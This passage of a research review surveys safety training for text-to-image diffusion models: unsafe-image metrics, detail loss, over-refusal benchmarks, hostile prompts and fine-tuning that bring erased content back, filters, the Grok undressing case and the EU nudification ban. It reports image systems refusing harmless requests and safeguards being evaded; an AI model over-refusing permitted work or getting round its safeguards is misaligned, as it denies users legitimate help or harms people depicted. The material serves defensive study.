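The constant is the same for every image of a prompt, so it does not affect the group comparisons in GRPO, the training algorithm. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of prompt match and safety.

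Suppose the score along v has half weight, and an explicit image scores 0.30 for its match with the prompt and −0.10 along v, for a total of 0.25. A clothed version of the same scene scores 0.26 and 0.05, for a total of 0.285, so training favours it. A harmless picture of something else might score 0.15 and 0.10, for a total of 0.20, which is below the explicit image. The reward therefore pushes the model towards a safe version of the requested scene, but a harmful image can still outscore a harmless one if it matches the prompt much more closely.

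Stable Diffusion 1.4 was fine-tuned on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 ordinary prompts in the style of GenEval. On I2P, the share of images that the Q16 classifier flagged as inappropriate fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. The overall GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%.

The paper's abstract also reports that nudity detections fell from 646 to 15, but that result comes from a different version of the model, which was trained without safe phrases and produced inappropriate images 33.43% of the time. The version that reduced inappropriate images to 18.07% had 31 nudity detections.

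The totals understate its success against nudity, because 342 of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits. Detections of breasts, genitals and buttocks fell from 304 to 4. Other harms also declined, even though every unsafe training prompt was about nudity. Violent images fell from 46.3% to 17.3%, while images of illegal activity fell only from 40.0% to 26.0%.

Part of the GenEval gain comes from practice on similar prompts. A model trained only on the nudity prompts reached 44.12%, which suggests that the safety training did not hurt performance on this test. FID, the statistical distance between generated and real images, worsened from 37.35 to 52.28. The team attributes this to training on generated images and doesn't consider it a sign of lower visual quality.

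The safe phrases were essential. When the team only penalised resemblance to the nudity prompts, the model produced structureless images that matched no prompt.

### What 18% means in use

The 18% rate applies to I2P prompts, which tend to produce inappropriate images. According to *SafeEditor* (2025), these prompts come from Lexica, a website for AI-generated pictures, so they resemble some real requests but not typical traffic. If 1% of ten million requests were like them, the original model would produce about 48,900 inappropriate images and the trained one about 18,100. The reduction is large, but few public services could accept the remaining images without filtering the output.

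Users can also retry a prompt. If every prompt had the same 18% chance of producing an inappropriate image, four attempts would produce at least one 55% of the time. Real prompts differ, so some would almost never produce an inappropriate image and others would do so almost every time. The average rate doesn't show how many of these high-risk prompts remain.

### How the detector shapes the result

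The 18% also depends on the classifier, Q16. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* calls Q16 conservative, so some flagged images may be harmless. Rates from different papers aren't comparable even when the papers use the same classifier and prompts. Over the six I2P categories other than sexual content, *SafeDiffusion-R1* gives an average of 45.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives 30.1% for the closely related version 1.5. The difference between these two models, neither of which has had safety training, is larger than the effect reported for some safety methods.

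Nudity counts vary for similar reasons. Most papers use the NudeNet detector, but with different labels and confidence thresholds. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine kinds of exposed body part, including feet and armpits, at a confidence of 0.6. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts only four, at 0.7, so a picture of someone in sandals could count as nudity in the first paper but not in the second.

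NudeNet also misses nudity and raises false alarms. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested it on three sets of images with clear nudity and measured an accuracy of only 58% to 73%, mostly because it missed body parts. *TEA* (2026) found many false alarms on images from FLUX.1-dev. On one set of prompts, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the untrained model's pictures, while LlavaGuard, which judges images against a written safety policy, flagged 11.5% of them.

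LlavaGuard's lower figure may not be right. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can detect images that look harmless but would help someone carry out a harmful plan. LlavaGuard caught 1.6% of them, while GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% when the researchers broke the judgement into separate conditions.

Comparisons within one paper are more reliable because the same detector scores every method. Some rankings also hold when the judge changes. *CGCE* (2025) presents an erasure method that scored well with NudeNet and still had the lowest unsafe rate on four of five benchmarks when GPT-4o mini judged the images. A low unsafe rate is not enough, since a model that drew only grey squares would score zero. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore also checks whether each picture still shows a relevant scene.

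### The loss of detail

Papers on safety training usually measure damage to ordinary images with FID and CLIPScore, which rates how well an image matches its caption overall. By these measures, DES appears to do almost no damage. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it improved FID from 17.23 to 16.23 and lowered CLIPScore only from 26.5 to 25.5.

Yousaf and colleagues repeated the comparison on about 4,000 prompts with TIFA, which uses 25,000 questions about the images to check whether they match the details of their prompts. DES scored 71.6, compared with 76.3 for the original model, a relative loss of 6.2%. On questions about food, the score fell from 84.1 to 71.1.

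Among the other safety methods in the table, RECE and MACE edit the model's weights, and AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against hostile prompts. The last column shows the average share of prompts that still produced nudity, over four sets of hostile prompts and one set of direct requests.

| Method | TIFA | Food | CLIPScore | FID | Unsafe prompts that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 84.1 | 26.5 | 17.23 | 67.6% |
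| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9 | 82.3 | 25.5 | 21.85 | 59.8% |
| RECE | 74.8 | 80.2 | 26.0 | 17.51 | 18.1% |
| MACE | 62.6 | 54.9 | 23.8 | 24.87 | 7.4% |
| DES | 71.6 | 71.1 | 25.5 | 16.23 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1 | 68.7 | 23.9 | 20.67 | 0.4% |
| SAGE | 75.4 | 83.5 | 26.4 | 15.93 | 1.2% |

Yousaf and colleagues call the good FID and CLIPScore results an illusion. This is fair for FID, which was better for DES than for the original model, but too harsh for CLIPScore, which ranks the methods in the same order as TIFA except for a tie between DES and Safe Latent Diffusion. However, a serious loss of detail changes CLIPScore only slightly. CLIPScore also doesn't show which categories are most affected. For DES, the score was nearly the same for food as for every other category.

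### Why the details disappear

Yousaf and colleagues trace the loss to the text encoder. They measure the spread of a set of prompts as the average squared distance of their embeddings from the mean embedding. Two embeddings at right angles have a spread of 0.5, and two at 60 degrees have a spread of 0.25. After DES training, the spread fell to 0.80 times its original value for harmless prompts and 0.68 times for food prompts. When embeddings move closer together, the denoiser has less information to distinguish "three golden retrievers" from "two golden retrievers".

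Training also changes which prompts are close to each other. The team compared each prompt's five nearest neighbours before and after training, and divided the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct prompts across the two lists. If three neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

Across TIFA question categories, the loss of accuracy under DES correlated with the spread ratio (−0.86) and the overlap (−0.90). There are only 11 categories, and both measures could reflect how far training moved the encoder.

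SAGE, the team's remedy, gives better evidence that the layout of the embeddings matters. It adds two terms to DES. The first penalises the encoder only when the embeddings' spread falls below its original value, so the encoder still has room to move unsafe prompts. The second preserves the original pattern of similarities between each harmless prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours.

The second term is risky because the original pattern also contains links to nudity. In a smaller test, a plain version of the term raised the success rate of unsafe prompts from 1.1% to 4.3%. SAGE avoids this by adding the "nudity" vector to the new embeddings before it compares the patterns, so the pattern has to hold even when an embedding shifts toward nudity.

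SAGE reached 75.4 on TIFA, only 0.9 points below the original model, and 83.5 on food. The neighbour term alone gave 76.0 but let 1.7% of unsafe prompts succeed, while the spread term alone gave 74.5 and let 1.1% succeed. Using both terms improves safety but loses a little detail.

Safety training lowers performance more on harder tasks. On 100 prompts averaging 66 words, GPT-4o scored the original model 56.1, SAGE 53.0 and DES 44.5. The loss also grows when the training covers more kinds of harm. A version of SAGE that targets violence and other harms as well as nudity cut the unsafe rate on six I2P categories from 30.1% to 1.4%, but its CLIPScore was 24.9, well below the nudity-only version's 26.4.

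SAGE needs a retrainable text encoder and a named concept to suppress. It doesn't apply to damage from methods that change only the denoiser, such as *SafeDiffusion-R1*.

### Do the results carry over to newer models?

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which date from 2022, and results differ even on the slightly newer version 2.1. On that version, SAGE lowered TIFA from 79.1 to 75.7, a loss almost four times as large as on version 1.4. With SAGE, direct sexual prompts succeeded 6.0% of the time, up from 1.2% on version 1.4, and the average success rate across all the unsafe prompt sets was 12.2%. AlignGuard had a similar TIFA score on version 2.1, at 75.9, but 36.5% of unsafe prompts succeeded.

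Liu and colleagues' own tests of AlignGuard are more encouraging. On SDXL, it cut the unsafe rate on I2P from 31% to 8%, but FID worsened from 68.9 to 75.2. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, FID rose by only about one point.

*GEM* (2026) adapts concept erasure to flow matching models, and *TEA* adapts text encoder training to them. TEA reduced the share of FLUX.1-dev images that LlavaGuard classified as unsafe from 11.5% and 20.7% on two sets of hostile prompts to well below 1% on both.

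The *SafeDiffusion-R1* reward should transfer easily to other models because it depends only on the prompt and the finished image, but the reported results are less likely to carry over. Stable Diffusion 1.4 readily generates nudity and gets most multi-object prompts wrong, so it has plenty of room to improve on both. A recent model trained on filtered images generates less nudity to begin with and scores much higher on GenEval, so the same training could easily lower its GenEval score.

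### Harmless requests that fail

A safety system can also fail by refusing harmless requests that only look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,600 such prompts in nine categories, along with 1,785 harmful prompts. One of the harmless prompts is a request for a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in Minecraft. The table shows results for the harmful prompts and for 1,800 of the harmless ones. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or draws something harmless.

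| System | Harmless prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, website | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| DALL-E 3, developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with an image checker | 2.0% | 19.5% |

These refusal rates are much higher than everyday ones because the team kept only prompts that another model often refused. Across systems and types of harm, the rate of refusing harmless prompts rose with the rate of responding safely to harmful ones (rank correlation 0.898). But the trade-off isn't fixed, since DALL-E 3's developer interface did better than FLUX1.1 Pro and Imagen 3 on both measures. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a filter that uses a language model to read the prompt.

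Some refusals were mistakes. DALL-E 3's website and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more harmless prompts about illegal activities than harmful ones. They rejected a video game scene about planning smuggling routes but accepted a realistic version of the same scene.

Rewriting the prompt before generation reduces refusals but can change the request. For prompts about illegal activities, rewriting cut the refusal rate on DALL-E 3's website from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning.

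Newer systems still differ widely in how often they refuse requests. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of all requests and 44.0% of those about race. Some of the refused prompts were neutral, including one about Bangladesh's social environment toward women. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3% of requests, but it still sometimes refuses harmless requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests tools for interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. In *FVH-Bench*, where every request was for an image with a harmful use, it refused only 5.4%.

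Refusal rates like these describe whole services, including their filters. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that most of GPT-5's harmless results on unsafe requests came from refusals, while none of the open models it tested refused. Diffusion models with safety trained into their weights can't refuse, but their images may omit or change parts of a harmless request that looks dangerous. Cheng and colleagues excluded such models from OVERT, and TIFA's prompts are not written to look dangerous. Running OVERT's harmless prompts through a safety-trained model, then using questions to check whether the images match the prompts, as TIFA does, would measure these omissions and changes directly.

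## Hostile prompts, altered models and changing rules

A model can pass every safety test and still produce forbidden pictures after release. Most tests use a fixed set of prompts, the weights as the developer left them and the rules of the day. All three can change:

- Hostile users word their prompts to get forbidden content. Ordinary users also write prompts unlike those in training, but they aren't looking for failures.
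- People who download a model's weights can fine-tune them, which means training them further on images of their own. Most want a particular style or face, but fine-tuning can bring back forbidden content whether they want it or not.
- Norms and laws can change, so that a picture the developer once allowed becomes illegal.

Determined people can evade every kind of safeguard in use today. Safeguards differ in how often they fail and how much they degrade ordinary images.

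### Why a good average is no guarantee

Most safety training lowers the average harm over a set of prompts. Suppose one prompt in a million still produces a forbidden picture every time. If users chose prompts at random, the model would fail once in a million requests, and a tester who tried 30,000 random prompts would have a 3% chance of seeing a failure. But a hostile user who finds one of these prompts can use it repeatedly, and there are many to find. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 make 10⁴⁰ possible prompts, so 10³⁴ of them would produce a forbidden picture.

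Fine-tuning causes a similar problem by changing the model's weights. Ordinary safety training measures harm only at the current weights. Fine-tuning moves the model to nearby weights where harm was not measured, and nothing in the safety training objective makes those weights safe.

### Training against hostile prompts

Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case. For a forbidden concept c, it looks for the weights w that minimise

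(highest harm over inputs c′ close to c) + λ · (damage to other images)

AdvUnlearn is one of the text encoder methods that Yousaf and colleagues tested. It alternates between searching for inputs that the current model handles badly and training the model on those inputs with the erasure loss.

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the training target matters as much as the hostile inputs. Methods like ESD build their target from one word, such as "nudity", and may leave the model's response to related words mostly intact. AEGIS instead updates the target during training so that it represents the whole family of related words. The table shows how often each method still produced nudity on prompts that always produced it in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

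| Method | Prompts as written | Hostile versions |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 20% | 76% |
| AdvUnlearn | 15% | 65% |
| ESD with the new target | 6% | 26% |
| AdvUnlearn with the new target | 1.4% | 5.6% |

Yousaf and colleagues measured an average rate of only 0.4% for AdvUnlearn. They tested a version that changes the text encoder, whereas *AEGIS* describes erasure as a change to the denoiser, and the hostile prompts also differed. A low rate on one set of hostile prompts is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on another.

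In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem within a single comparison. They erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several methods and ran seven hostile tests on each. One method was STEREO, which alternates between searching for hostile inputs and erasing further. With another, AdvUnlearn, the style returned at most 2% of the time on five tests, but 44% and 68% of the time on the other two.

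| Method | Ordinary prompts | Worst of seven hostile tests | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 96% | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 2% | 60% | 14.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 68% | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| STEREO | 0% | 46% | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 14.7 | 26.5 |

Xiang and colleagues explain that most methods change how the model responds to certain words but leave its ability to draw the content. VisualErase trains on pairs of images instead. For nudity, an editing model adds clothes to each of 109 pictures and leaves the rest of the scene alone. Training adds noise to the original picture and teaches the denoiser to recover the clothed one. The noise estimate that achieves this is

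target = (xₜ − √aₜ · clothed image) / √(1 − aₜ)

Suppose a value in the original image is 0.8 and the clothed version has 0.2 in the same place. With √aₜ = 0.6, √(1 − aₜ) = 0.8 and noise of 0.5, the noisy value is 0.88. The target for the model's noise estimate is 0.95 instead of 0.5, because removing that much noise gives the clothed version's 0.2. The model learns this target with the prompt and with an empty prompt. A second loss keeps its estimates on the clothed images close to the original model's.

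Across the seven tests, the highest rate was 8% for a celebrity's face and 0.1% for nudity. These are the best results here, but they cover one old model and one example of each kind of concept. The nudity judge was built on LlavaGuard, which can miss harmful images. Failure on other tests is also possible.

Image quality probably suffers more than FID and the CLIP score indicate. AdvUnlearn barely changed either measure in the table, but it scored much lower than the original model on TIFA's detailed questions. *VisualErase* would need a similar test before anyone could conclude that its protection does little harm to image quality.

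### Safety that lasts through fine-tuning

*Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) found that harmful content can return after fine-tuning even when the new training images are harmless. ResAlign, from Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, tries to prevent this by simulating the fine-tuning in advance. Its loss is

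H(w) + α · Q(w) + β · [H(w′) − H(w)]

H measures harm, Q measures how far the model's output on harmless prompts has moved from the original, and w′ stands for the weights after simulated fine-tuning. The last term penalises any rise in harm. If β were 0.8, harm after fine-tuning would count four times as much as harm before it.

It is difficult to work out how a change in the starting weights, w, affects the fine-tuned weights, w′, because following every fine-tuning step would take too much memory. ResAlign instead treats w′ as the weights that minimise the fine-tuning loss plus a penalty of ½ · ‖w′ − w‖² for moving away from w. For a single weight, changing the starting value by 1 then changes the final value by 1/(1 + k), where k is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. If the user's images strongly determine a weight, k is large and the starting value has little effect, so training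 concentrates on weights whose starting values have more effect.

A developer can't know how people will fine-tune the model, so ResAlign varies the images and training settings in the fine-tuning it simulates. The next table shows the share of images generated from I2P's sexual prompts that had detected nudity, before and after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets.

| Method | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
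|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | not reported | not reported | 16.90 |
| ESD | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.1% | 16.88 |
| SafeGen | 12.0% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 17.11 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8% | 10.4% | 29.8% | 18.31 |
| ResAlign | 0.1% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 18.18 |

AdvUnlearn lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. ResAlign did much better, although its rate also rose. With four other combinations of fine-tuning method and dataset, its rate stayed at or below 0.5%. On SDXL, the rate rose from 3.3% to 4.4% after fine-tuning on DreamBench++ and to 5.9% after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB.

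Most of the improvement came from varying the simulated data. After fine-tuning on DreamBench++, the rate was 22.7% without simulation, 18.3% with simulation on fixed data, 3.2% with varied data and 1.9% when the settings were varied too. FID was about 18 in all four versions, so the loss of quality comes from the erasure itself and not from making it last.

Another drawback accompanies ResAlign's low rates: unsafe prompts can produce distorted, mosaic-like images, because its harm loss rewards the model for denoising unsafe pictures badly. Developers who want usable pictures can substitute ESD's loss, which is designed to produce a meaningful safe picture, but they get less protection. With that loss, the nudity rate was 6.1% before fine-tuning and 8.2% and 11.8% after it.

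Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. If fine-tuning moves the weights in random directions, the expected rise in harm depends on the curvature of the harm loss, and ResAlign should favour flat regions, where small changes have little effect. The explanation is only approximate because real fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in random directions. When the fine-tuning data included harmful images, the rate rose for every method. Li and colleagues consider perfect resistance to such fine-tuning difficult, if not impossible, because pretrained models are good at learning new content.

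*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) describes a newer defence that protects a model after another party has erased a concept from it, using about six minutes of extra training. The method records the model's internal activity on concepts that look similar to the erased one, such as pearls and eggs for golf balls, and finds the main directions in that activity. It then removes the part of each training update that lies along those directions.

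In tests without this defence, Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth stage of fine-tuning. With it, the style peaked at 28.6%, just below the 30% threshold. The defence delayed the return of golf balls from the first stage to the fourth, but with a different erasure method it didn't delay their return. It also couldn't repair an erasure that had already failed. One model still drew golf balls 80% of the time before any fine-tuning.

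Experiments by Aladawi and colleagues show that their method usefully delays the return of erased concepts during later fine-tuning, and that for some concepts the effect lasts. They claim that the geometry guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the method restricts only the developer's extra updates, not a later user's training, and fine-tuning did bring back one erased concept, golf balls.

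*Safety Alignment Backfires* proposes keeping the safety training in a separate LoRA. The developer removes it before fine-tuning, so that training on new images can't alter it, and reattaches it afterwards. This suits companies that sell fine-tuning as a service, because they control every step. It offers little protection for downloadable weights, because users can leave the LoRA off.

### What filters add

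A hosted service can check prompts before generation, which saves the computation of drawing a picture it would discard. It can also check the finished pictures, which catches harm that the prompt didn't reveal. *HOSE* (2026) describes a widely used image checker that replaces flagged pictures with black frames, and says that critics see filters as surface-level patches.

The criticism is too harsh for hosted services. In the earlier example of ten million requests, safety training still left about 18,100 inappropriate images. A filter that caught 95% of them would leave about 900. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless images, it would block about 100,000 of them, or about 85% of all the images it blocked.

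The filter might catch fewer than 95% of the remaining unsafe images if it resembles the classifier used in training. Safety training removes the unsafe images the classifier recognises, so the classifier is more likely to miss those that remain. A filter built on a different model, or on people's reports, is more useful because it makes different mistakes.

Filters also let a company block a new kind of request within hours. The company can limit how many pictures an account makes and suspend accounts that break the rules. These measures don't change the model, so they offer no dependable protection once its weights are public.

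### What failed in the Grok case

Grok is a chatbot that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built into the social network X. In December 2025 and January 2026, users gave it photographs of real people, mostly women, and asked it to undress them. Free Malaysia Today's *Grok sexual images draw rebuke, France flags content as illegal* reported that Grok also published images of minors in minimal clothing, apparently against xAI's policy. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*, deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh estimated that Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour.

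Neither article identifies the type of image model Grok used. Free Malaysia Today mentions that Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux, had previously worked with X, but doesn't connect the company's models to these pictures. The case is therefore not evidence for or against any method of aligning diffusion models.

The xAI case shows how several kinds of failure can combine. xAI's policy already prohibited sexualised images of minors, so in those cases the safeguards failed to enforce it. An xAI employee promised tighter guardrails, but the articles don't show whether the model's training, its filters or both were at fault.

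For images of adults, xAI's policy was part of the problem. The company had marketed Grok as more permissive than its competitors and had introduced a "Spicy Mode" that allowed partial nudity. It prohibited pornography using real people's likenesses, but a picture of a real woman in a bikini may not count as pornography, and it can still be abusive if she didn't consent. The image doesn't show whether she consented, so better training or a more accurate nudity detector couldn't fully solve this problem.

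Product design made the harm worse because users could tag Grok in a post and its images appeared publicly on the same network.

The fixes were also product changes. X blocked all users from editing images of real people into revealing clothing and limited image generation to paying subscribers. In countries where such pictures are illegal, it also blocked users from creating images of real people in underwear or similar clothing. The editing block applies regardless of consent, so it also forbids edits that people want of themselves. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of global revenue.

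### More illegal images and a new ban

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026), a British organisation that monitors child sexual abuse material online, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports 6,310 images in those six months and just over 4,500 in the previous year, so the monthly rate was about 2.8 times as high. The count includes only still images that analysts judged illegal, so it also depends on what they looked for and what people reported. It doesn't separate images made with hosted services from those made with altered open models.

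A service can add filters, but controlling altered models requires laws that apply to the people who make and share them. In Britain, it is illegal to adapt an AI model to create child sexual abuse material or to distribute such a model.

A European Union ban on AI nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026. It covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual or intimate content made without consent, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It applies to realistic images, video and audio of identifiable people. *Εφαρμογές «γυμνοποίησης»* (2026), in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, reports that providers can't offer systems capable of producing this material on the EU market unless the systems include adequate technical safeguards against it. The ban also covers people who deploy or use a system to produce such material.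 Legal nudity is not affected, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

Sadia Berdaï, an official at Luxembourg's data protection authority, said the ban concerns a system's intended purpose and use, not the technology itself, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The ban therefore doesn't prohibit image generators in general. The word "adequate" is hard for developers to apply because it doesn't specify a permitted failure rate that they could use as a limit in training. A hosted service can point to its filters and blocked edits, but the developer of a downloadable model can't count on either staying in place.

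Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. Its draft guidelines on applying the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

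Early enforcement looks uneven. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* (2026) reports that a German think tank found nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires. The ban will probably affect large companies first, since they have more to lose and regulators can find them easily.

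### Adding a rule without losing the others

A new rule can make a model unacceptable even though its weights haven't changed. Companies can update a hosted service's filters immediately, but changing the model takes more training, and each round of training can undo something that worked. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) notes that fine-tuning methods need another training run for every new target.

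In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when requests to erase concepts arrive one at a time. They took a version of Stable Diffusion that could draw 60 styles and 20 kinds of object, and erased 12 concepts in sequence. The erased concepts stayed erased, but the model soon lost unrelated abilities, and after the twelfth request it no longer produced meaningful pictures.

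Starting again from the original model and erasing all the concepts together preserved far more, but it takes longer with each new request. If the time is proportional to the number of concepts, redoing everything after each of 12 requests takes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 units of time, compared with 12 for erasing them in sequence.

Lee and colleagues trace the damage to the distance between the new weights and the original ones. That distance grew with every request in the sequence but stayed nearly constant when they erased everything together. If d is the distance, the rise in the loss on other concepts is at most

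slope · d + ½ · curvature · d²

The slope is small near the end of pretraining, so the second term matters most as d grows. Twelve equal changes in the same direction would make that term 144 times as large as one change would. Longer training alone doesn't explain the extra distance, because it remained when both approaches used similar numbers of steps.

Developers can limit how much erasure changes a model by penalising changes from the previous version, updating only the weights that matter most to the new target, or erasing each concept in a separate copy and merging the copies. Merging preserved unrelated abilities best, but all three methods were worse at preserving concepts close to the target, such as cats after bears were erased.

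Lee and colleagues use a language model to list related concepts, then protect them by removing any part of each update that would change how the image model processes their names. If the update is (3, 4) and a related concept lies along (1, 0), the method applies only (0, 4). This gave the best results on related concepts, and combining it with the other remedies helped further.

When Lee and colleagues moved the weights gradually from the original model towards the erased one, many concepts did not visibly change until a threshold, where they disappeared abruptly. A merged model that falls just short of the threshold for one concept may still draw that concept as well as before. Developers who merge a new safety LoRA with several old ones therefore have to retest every earlier rule.

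Replacing a component can be simpler than retraining the model. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) erases concepts by editing only the CLIP text encoder. The edited encoder also worked in Flux without further training, and in a Stable Diffusion model that others had fine-tuned for better-looking images. A service could switch to the edited encoder quickly, but anyone who had already downloaded the original could keep using it.

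Most of the evidence on repeated updates comes from art styles and everyday objects, which are easier to check than violence or hate. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) adds that erasure needs extra care on newer flow matching models. Lee and colleagues leave open how resistance to hostile users changes over a series of erasures, so developers don't yet know whether later erasures weaken the protection from earlier ones.
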